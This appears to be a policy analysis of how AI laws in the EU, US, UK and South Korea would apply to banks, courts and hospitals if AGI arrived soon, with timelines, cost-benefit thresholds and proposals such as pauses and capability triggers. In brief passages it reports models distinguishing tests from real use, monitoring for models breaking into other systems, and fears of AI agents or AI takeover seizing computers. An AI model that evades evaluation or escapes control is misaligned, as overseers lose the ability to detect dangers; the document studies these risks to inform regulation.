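None of these failed predictions involved a machine that could do the whole job. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run, but he excludes the case where AI becomes AGI. Until then, doctors can spend the time AI saves them on their other tasks, but AGI could do many of those tasks too.

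Past failures are the weakest guide to AGI's effects where the tool wasn't good enough. AGI would by definition be able to handle the unusual scans that confuse today's models, and it could give the competent legal advice that DoNotPay advertised. Watson's problem would be harder to solve completely, since even AGI would need evidence about which cancer treatments work.

Radiology is a better guide to jobs where a licensed person must sign off on the work, even when a machine is good enough to do it, than to jobs without that rule. More capable AI wouldn't change Medicare's payment rule or oblige an insurer to cover software, and cheaper scans might again lead doctors to order more. No such rule protects paralegals' or credit analysts' jobs. If AGI could do all their work, cheaper services would create jobs for people only where customers or employers still wanted a person.

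## Will AI laws for these sectors apply in time?

Most AI laws that affect banks, courts and hospitals are due to apply before the two-to-five-year window opens in December 2028. Older rules on professional licences, bank models and medical devices already apply to AI. The broadest new law is the EU AI Act, whose main duties for these sectors start in December 2027 and August 2028. American states have passed narrower laws much faster.

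| Law | Sector affected | Proposed | Applies from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, sensitive uses | Consumer credit scoring; courts | April 2021 | 2 December 2027 | Risk controls, records and human oversight |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Medical devices | April 2021 | 2 August 2028 | The same, usually with an outside assessment |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Published safety plans; incident reports |
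| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Published safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurance | February 2024 | 1 January 2025 | A clinician must make any decision to refuse care as unnecessary |
| Illinois therapy law | Mental healthcare | Early 2025 | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Lending; healthcare | 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Risk management, explanations and human oversight |
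| White House accord (voluntary) | Frontier developers | September 2026 | December 2026 to January 2027 | Internal controls, outside auditors and board review |

The EU will have taken more than six and a half years to go from proposing its AI law to applying the first duties for high-risk AI, while California's law on frontier developers took one year. If the EU proposed a new law in December 2026 and took as long again, the law would apply in July 2033, well after the two-to-five-year period ends. A new law on California's timetable could apply before that period begins.

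### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, applies the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that credit scoring and the administration of justice fall under the earlier date and medical devices under the later one. Some healthcare software also falls under the earlier date, because the list of sensitive uses includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

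Much of what AI does in the three sectors belongs to neither group. The credit rule covers loans to people, not companies, and excludes fraud detection. The court rule covers AI that helps a judge or arbitrator research and apply the law, but not the tools lawyers use to prepare a case. Software that only writes up a consultation usually isn't a medical device. For customer service, the main duty is to tell people they are talking to AI, which has applied since August 2026. The delay didn't change that duty (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

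Suppose a software company sells a bank a system that scores mortgage applicants. The company is the "provider" and must:

- identify risks and reduce them throughout the system's life
- check the training data for errors and bias
- keep technical documents and make the system log what it does
- tell the bank how accurate the system is and where it fails
- design it so that a person can understand, overrule and stop it
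- monitor it after the sale and report serious incidents.

As the "deployer", the bank must follow the provider's instructions, put trained staff in charge of oversight, keep the logs and tell applicants that AI plays a part in the decision. Before first using the system, the bank must also assess how the system could affect people's rights.

Providers of AI systems for credit and courts assess their own compliance, so a regulator may not examine a system until it is in use. Most medical AI needs an independent assessor.

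Systems already on the market are exempt at first. A company that first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027, for example, can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities, which would include most courts, must still comply by 2 August 2030, 20 months into the two-to-five-year window. The exemption probably helps traditional scorecards more than products built on frontier models, because replacing the underlying model would presumably count as a significant change.

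### Why the dates moved

The duties for sensitive uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that enforce the law were behind schedule. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and companies need standards to know what to measure. Starting without them would have raised costs and left each country to interpret the rules differently.

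According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 and the new law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Members of the European Parliament backed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The EU can therefore change an AI law in about eight months when a deadline is close and most politicians agree. But postponing a duty is easier than writing the standards and hiring the staff it depends on.

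Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension, since the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards appear. But preparations are still behind. In October 2026, legal consultant Andres Ojaver said EU countries were still setting up their market surveillance authorities, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026).

Europeans still have some protection during the delay. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that this restriction can cover credit scores. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

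### American states and the White House

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026, as Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported. The nearest thing to national rules for frontier developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control:

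1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it independently.
4. A committee of independent board members reviews the audits and makes the company fix any problems.

At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed on dates for these steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold the first board committee meeting by then.

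This is much faster than any law, and it covers models that the public has never used. But the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and each company hires its own auditor. It also contains nothing specific to loans, court cases or medical treatment, so even full compliance would not settle whether a bank may let AI refuse a mortgage.

The administration may yet do more with existing law. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A new "Super Intelligence Force" is considering how liability law applies to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group will report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

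The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them. In 2024, Colorado had passed the American law most like the EU's, covering important decisions in lending, healthcare and legal services. After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect, with one based mainly on giving people notice.

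The state laws on frontier developers have survived so far, but they deal with catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. An incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage, so a model that wrongly refused thousands of mortgages wouldn't normally qualify. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

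The state laws on healthcare are narrower but affect patients directly. In California, an insurer may use AI to review a claim, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by AI alone. Licensed therapists there may use AI for supporting work such as scheduling and notes.

More state laws are likely. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress and took full control of six more states. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may act before Congress does (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

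### Britain and South Korea

The UK has no general AI law. It relies on existing regulators to apply the rules they already enforce, so a bank answers to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for how it treats customers whether a person or an AI system deals with them. Because these rules are already in force, they would cover AGI as soon as a bank used it. The drawback is that firms have to work out for themselves what general rules mean for AI.

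In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that this "wait-and-see" approach in finance risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system. More than three-quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI. The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and which managers are responsible when it causes harm. It also wanted regulators to test how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI.

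Its most urgent criticism concerned suppliers. Since the start of 2025, regulators have been able to supervise suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but only once the Treasury designates them. A year later, it had designated none. If many banks adopted one company's AGI, regulators would need that power immediately, but designating the company and setting up supervision would take time.

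South Korea passed a broad law much faster than the EU. Parliament merged several bills from 2024 into the AI Basic Act, approved it that December, and gave companies about a year to prepare. The Act treats AI as "high-impact" in areas such as loan screening, healthcare and medical devices. Companies must manage the risks, explain results as far as is technically possible and keep people in charge. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Such a fine would hardly affect a large bank, so South Korea got its law sooner partly by making it weaker.

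### If AGI arrived in 2028

If a developer released AGI in June 2028, the EU's duties for AI in credit scoring and courts would have applied for six months, and those for medical devices would start to apply two months later. The duties would arrive nearly in time, but many would be poorly suited to AGI.

The EU's high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose, which its provider normally decides. AGI sold as a general assistant isn't high-risk just because it could score mortgage applicants. If a bank uses it for that, the bank can become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The developer must then supply documents, describe known weaknesses and allow testing. But the European Parliament and Council exempt a developer that has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave a bank responsible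 for a system that it can't properly examine. A careful bank would refuse to use AGI on those terms, though some banks might use it anyway.

Banks may not be able to avoid the rules by having an employee approve every decision. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, AI's actual influence on a decision about a worker matters even if a person formally makes the decision. The same reasoning would presumably apply to loans.

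Accuracy rules also suit narrow tools best. A provider can test a mortgage system on 100,000 old loans and tell the bank how often the system was wrong. No equivalent test covers everything a hospital might ask of AGI. Human oversight is also a problem, because reviewers must be able to recognise a system's mistakes, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable than they are.

Other duties, such as logging, monitoring and incident reporting, would work well for AGI because they apply to whatever the system does, including things nobody expected. The Californian and Illinois healthcare laws would also work as written, because they reserve decisions for people however good the AI is. But if AGI became clearly safer than clinicians, those laws would keep patients from benefiting fully until legislators changed them.

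Rules based on computing power could weaken with time. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", which brings its strictest duties for developers. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ calculations in 2026 would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2029, which is below both California's threshold and the EU's. The first AGI would almost certainly exceed both thresholds, but later imitations that need less computing power might not. The European Commission can lower the EU's threshold or designate a smaller model as a systemic risk without a new law.

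The laws also start to apply at different moments. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that it mainly covers companies that put systems into use or place systems and models on the EU market. An American developer that kept AGI for its own research would probably fall outside it. California's law goes further by requiring the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. It therefore gives the state some warning at the capability date, while the EU's main protections begin closer to the deployment date.

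### Who would check?

When a developer builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, can inspect the company's offices, demand access to the system and order the company to keep its data. To force cooperation, it can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day. These powers could produce much better evidence than METR's investigation, for which METR needed Anthropic's permission and had to accept the company's redactions.

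But the European Parliament and Council left national authorities to supervise AI in medical devices and courts, as well as many AI systems provided by financial institutions. In Germany, for example, the financial regulator BaFin will check AI in regulated financial services. Financial regulators understand banking, but they may know far less than the AI Office about the underlying models. If a national authority suspects a problem in a system that the AI Office supervises, the office has up to four months to decide whether to act. The time horizon of the best models has recently been doubling about every four months.

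Staffing is the other weakness. The AI Office had just over 125 staff in 2025, and many of them worked on research funding and policy. The July law requires "adequate resources" for enforcement but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

Consider a hypothetical national regulator with 20 AI specialists and 400 systems to supervise. If a full examination takes two people three months, the regulator can do 40 a year and reach each system once a decade. If developers update their systems every four months, each will go through 30 versions between examinations. The regulator could use AI to examine more systems, but would then need a way to check that AI as well.

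American regulators have less access. A presidential order from June 2026 set up government review of frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily, according to Crowell & Moring. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models, but only if developers agree. If a company withheld its AGI from both governments in 2028, no AI-specific law in either country would require a safety test before a bank, law firm or hospital could buy it.

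## Does a short timeline justify acting before the evidence is in?

Legislators who want safety tests in place before AGI arrives would have to start before they know whether it is coming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Rules written early may therefore be useless or harmful, but waiting leaves people unprotected. The report makes no policy recommendations.

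### Why waiting could be costly

Legislatures work slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Even California's law on frontier developers, which passed quickly, took a year. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that time.

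Some harms also can't be undone. A bank can compensate a customer it wrongly refused, but a court can't give back months in prison, and a hospital can't reverse a fatal dose. A developer also can't recall an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that such models could have dangerous hacking abilities, and much worse biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months, or by January 2028. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by some point between March and September 2027. Both men run AI companies. Their warnings are about security, so the warnings support early rules on hacking more than early rules on lending or medical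 advice.

Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence, because the companies hold most of it and, as Mother Jones notes, decide who may see it. Legislators who want proof before they regulate may first have to pass a law requiring the companies to disclose it.

Governments may also intervene without established rules. Axios reports that a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June 2026, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no set procedure to follow. Any bank that relied on a frozen model would have needed another way to do the work. Even a poor law might have been easier to plan for than an improvised order.

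### What the economists signed

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a joint statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

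The statement's signatories think AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They think it could bring large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now by studying these effects and building institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

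The statement's signatories don't predict AGI within five years or propose a particular law. The organisers kept the wording vague, which helped people as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson agree on it. The statement is good evidence that many economists think preparation can't wait for proof, but it doesn't help decide whether, for example, a bank should need permission to let AI refuse a loan.

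Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, argued in the announcement that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". In his view, societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine, and thought that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it.

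The US Congress required inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838, after explosions had killed many passengers, and passed a much stricter law in 1852 because the first had failed to stop the explosions. Legislators learned from the accidents what needed fixing, but passengers died in the meantime. Waiting for evidence is easier to defend when accidents are local and separate than when hundreds of banks or hospitals use the same model.

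### Why early rules could misfire

Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, warns that many proposed laws treat AI as a fixed technology, so their definitions may not cover the next generation of models. The EU's approach already has this weakness because it relies on a system's intended purpose.

Rules can also protect established firms from competition. Suppose a rule costs £2 million a year to follow. A bank with £10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, but a new lender with £10 million would spend 20%. Amodei wants AI laws to apply only to frontier companies, which would spare small developers. That exemption wouldn't help a small lender or law firm if a sector regulator imposed the same duties on everyone who uses AI.

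Delay also harms people, although the harm is harder to see. Los Angeles may have 1,200 wrongful debt judgments a year. If an AI assistant would catch half of them, a rule that held it back for two years would leave 1,200 people with wrongful judgments it would have caught. Patients are harmed in the same way when they wait longer for a diagnosis because a safe tool is still awaiting approval.

Hassabis has argued both for acting early and for waiting. In his July essay, he called for urgent action on risks that might arise as AGI gets closer. Kanchwala reports that in October Hassabis argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Yet a week earlier he had reportedly warned a summit in Dublin that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless safety standards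 rose.

These positions are compatible if he wants to build an institution now and let it write binding rules later, which is roughly what his July essay proposes. But he also writes there that mandatory tests could follow quickly, and someone who takes the October remark literally could use it to oppose them indefinitely. The remark would be useful advice only if it included a way to tell when people understand the technology well enough.

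Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, prefer resilience, which means limiting damage and speeding up recovery however capable AI becomes. They are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies. For a bank, resilience might mean having a second supplier and staff who can take over. Resilience works well against failures that an institution can survive, but less well against harm from which nobody can recover.

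### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation shows how likely AGI has to be for early action to pay. Suppose legislators can start on a law in January 2027 or wait until January 2029 for better evidence, and that either way the law takes two years to pass and apply. The early law would apply from January 2029 and the late one from January 2031. Then let

- *p* be the chance that AGI arrives before the late law would apply
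- *L* be the loss that starting early would prevent if it does
- *C* be the cost of having started early if it doesn't.

Starting early gains *L* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It pays on average if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If *L* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 10%. People who think AGI will probably not arrive in time can still have good reason to act, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down.

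The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 7% by January 2031. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027, so 60% by January 2031 is a reasonable figure for someone with short timelines. The table uses invented costs and losses to show how the two forecasters would apply the formula.

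| Proposed rule | C | L | Threshold | At 7% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals must report AI errors that harm patients | £1 million | £20 million | 5% | Act | Act |
| An outside tester must examine any AI that a bank uses for lending | £10 million | £40 million | 20% | Wait | Act |
| Court staff must repeat every file check that AI has done | £90 million | £30 million | 75% | Wait | Wait |

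The two forecasters disagree about whether to adopt the rule only when *L* is between about two-thirds of *C* and 13 times *C*. Outside that range, they make the same choice even though they expect AGI at different times. If a rule costs little and the harm is serious, a better forecast would not change the decision. Waiting for one would be worthwhile if the rule were expensive and the harm only moderately larger than its cost.

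The relevant date also depends on the harm. An AI system that can break into banks is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if no bank has bought it, but AGI can't make unfair lending decisions until banks use it. If banks take two years to deploy AGI, it would have to exist by January 2029 to cause unfair refusals by January 2031. The median expert gives AGI a 4% chance of existing by the earlier date, compared with about 7% by the later one. A short timeline is therefore a better reason to hurry with rules for developers than with rules for lenders.

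### What the calculation leaves out

If a law has only a 50% chance of working, *L* counts for half, and the threshold for a loss nine times the cost rises from 10% to 18%. If AGI arrives before January 2029, even the early law will come too late to prevent some of the harm. But some rules would also help with today's AI, which lowers *C*. For example, a hospital that reports AI errors learns from them even if AGI never arrives.

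The calculation also counts avoiding a bad law as a benefit of waiting, but leaves out what legislators might learn in the meantime. With two more years, they could learn how to write a cheaper or better rule. Waiting therefore makes more sense when a flawed law would be hard to repeal, but legislators have more reason to act early if the harm from delay would be hard to undo. They could compromise by passing a temporary law, which they would later have to decide whether to renew.

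Adding up gains and losses also hides who gains and who loses. A rule that makes patients wait might save an insurer money, and we can't tell from the total whether that is fair. The probability of early AGI can also change, because a law that slows AI development lowers it.

The formula is least useful when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* is 999 times *C*, the threshold is 0.1%, and almost any warning would justify almost any law. Christiano accepts that nobody can calculate *p* for the AI takeover he fears, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing AI policy on such probabilities at all. People can still reasonably act on a danger they can't quantify, but they should defend the action with evidence about the danger and the law, because the formula's result would only reflect their assumptions.

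### Proposals aimed at the AI companies

Most of the prominent proposals concern how companies develop frontier models. They offer banks, courts and hospitals some protection against cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI, but little against ordinary mistakes.

| Proposal | What it would govern | Protection for a bank, court or hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier models before release | Tests for hacking and deception |
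| Amodei's three steps | Training, internal use and the pace of development | Fewer dangerous models; more time to prepare |
| Pause | All frontier development | More time to prepare |
| Capability triggers | Frontier models, or AI used in a sector | Depends on which tests the regulator chooses |
| Reporting, audits, fallback staff and retraining | Mainly institutions that use AI | Direct protection against errors and failures |

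Hassabis bases his proposed testing body on FINRA, an industry-funded private body that supervises American stockbrokers under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before the company could sell it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and it could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

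A private body can hire experts and change its tests faster than a legislature can pass a law. It would also get most of its money from the companies it tests, so Hassabis would give independent members a majority on its board. A bigger weakness is that his tests come just before release, when a company could already have been using AGI internally for months. METR's most worrying findings concerned internal use. He wanted the body to be running before the end of 2026, which leaves very little time to recruit staff who can test the most advanced models.

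In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He accepts that laws take time, so he wants companies to agree on standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

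The later steps depend on governments that have shown little interest in them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much easier than agreeing on limits. Embedding evaluators in AI companies has progressed further, and six METR staff now work inside Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR can stay only as long as Anthropic agrees.

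On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. Regulators could also block a dangerous model's release, training or internal use, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.

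If a company trains a new model every four months and relies on each one to build the next, the waiting period would stretch that cycle to at most six or seven months. The company would then train about two models a year instead of three. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep using the previous model while they waited. Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

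In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that audits would be effective, since a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would let developers improve safety without losing commercial advantage, which would suit Anthropic because it is already a leading developer. That commercial interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to let an independent agency set the limits.

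A pause would be simpler and much more drastic. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants a pause until security and alignment (making AI do what people intend) are much better. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

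Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available. But he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. That argument would also support a pause if other countries joined.

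A pause would do the three sectors less harm at first than its critics may expect. Banks could keep using the models they have, and hospitals could finish trials of existing tools. But the harm would grow with time, especially for patients who might benefit from drugs that only a better model could design. None of these proposals is likely to become federal law soon. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that a Democratic Congress would make a law more likely, but Trump could veto it.

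### Rules that apply only if AI reaches a set level

Legislators can avoid much of the guesswork by adopting a rule now and having it take effect only when AI passes a certain test. Amodei wants regulators to block training or deployment when a model crosses a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, though he hasn't proposed any thresholds.

Suppose an ordinary rule would cost £100 million if AGI didn't arrive and prevent £900 million of losses if it did. The rule is then worth adopting if the probability of AGI is above 10%. With a trigger, the tests cost £2 million, and a 10% chance of a false alarm adds £10 million on average. If the tests detect the danger in time 80% of the time, the rule prevents £720 million of losses on average. The threshold falls to 12 / (12 + 720), or 1.6%, so the forecaster who puts AGI at 7% would support the rule with a trigger.

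The hard part is testing whether a model has reached the trigger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. METR has also struggled to find tasks hard enough for the best models. The trigger must also leave time to respond. If a regulator needs a year to prepare and time horizons double every four months, they will grow eightfold in that year, so the regulator must set the trigger at one-eighth of the time horizon that worries it.

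Triggers could loosen rules as well as tighten them in banks and hospitals. A medical regulator might allow AI to renew more kinds of prescription once independent doctors had agreed with a set share of its decisions, and withdraw that permission if its record worsened. Patients would benefit sooner if AI improved quickly, without the legislature having to predict when that would happen.

### Measures that help on any timeline

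Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it would take too long to carry out should superintelligence arrive in 2027, or if it would fail should the crucial events come later. Few plans for controlling superintelligence avoid both faults, but several modest measures for banks, courts and hospitals do.

Incident reporting is the cheapest precaution. It lets a hospital that finds its AI has confused two drugs warn others that use the same model. A regulator needs to know the model, the version, the mistake and whether a person noticed it. Banks and hospitals may fear lawsuits if they report their own errors. Aviation is a useful precedent because American pilots have been able to report many mistakes confidentially to NASA since the 1970s, with some protection from penalties.

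Fallback staff can take over urgent work if an AI model fails or suddenly becomes unavailable. Suppose AI handles 1,000 disputed payments a day, 200 of them urgent, and a trained employee can handle 20 a day. The bank would need 50 people to handle all the disputes but only ten to handle the urgent ones. Those ten would also need regular practice, since the study of Polish colonoscopy doctors suggests that skills may fade when AI helps every day. A court could keep enough staff to process evictions and bail hearings without AI.

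Audit access lets a regulator or an outside expert examine how an AI system reached its results. Institutions can secure much of this access by contract without waiting for a law. A bank could refuse to buy a system unless the supplier keeps logs, gives notice of updates and lets the bank's regulator run its own tests. A small clinic has much less bargaining power, so it would gain more from a legal right to the same access.

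Retraining is the hardest measure to get right in advance, because nobody knows which skills employers will still want. A bank that trains 500 credit analysts as programmers could be preparing them for work that AI takes over sooner than credit analysis. Training people to check AI's work is safer in the near term, though AGI might eventually do that too. Governments could prepare the funding now and release it when payroll records show that jobs in an occupation are disappearing, so the courses match the jobs available at that point.
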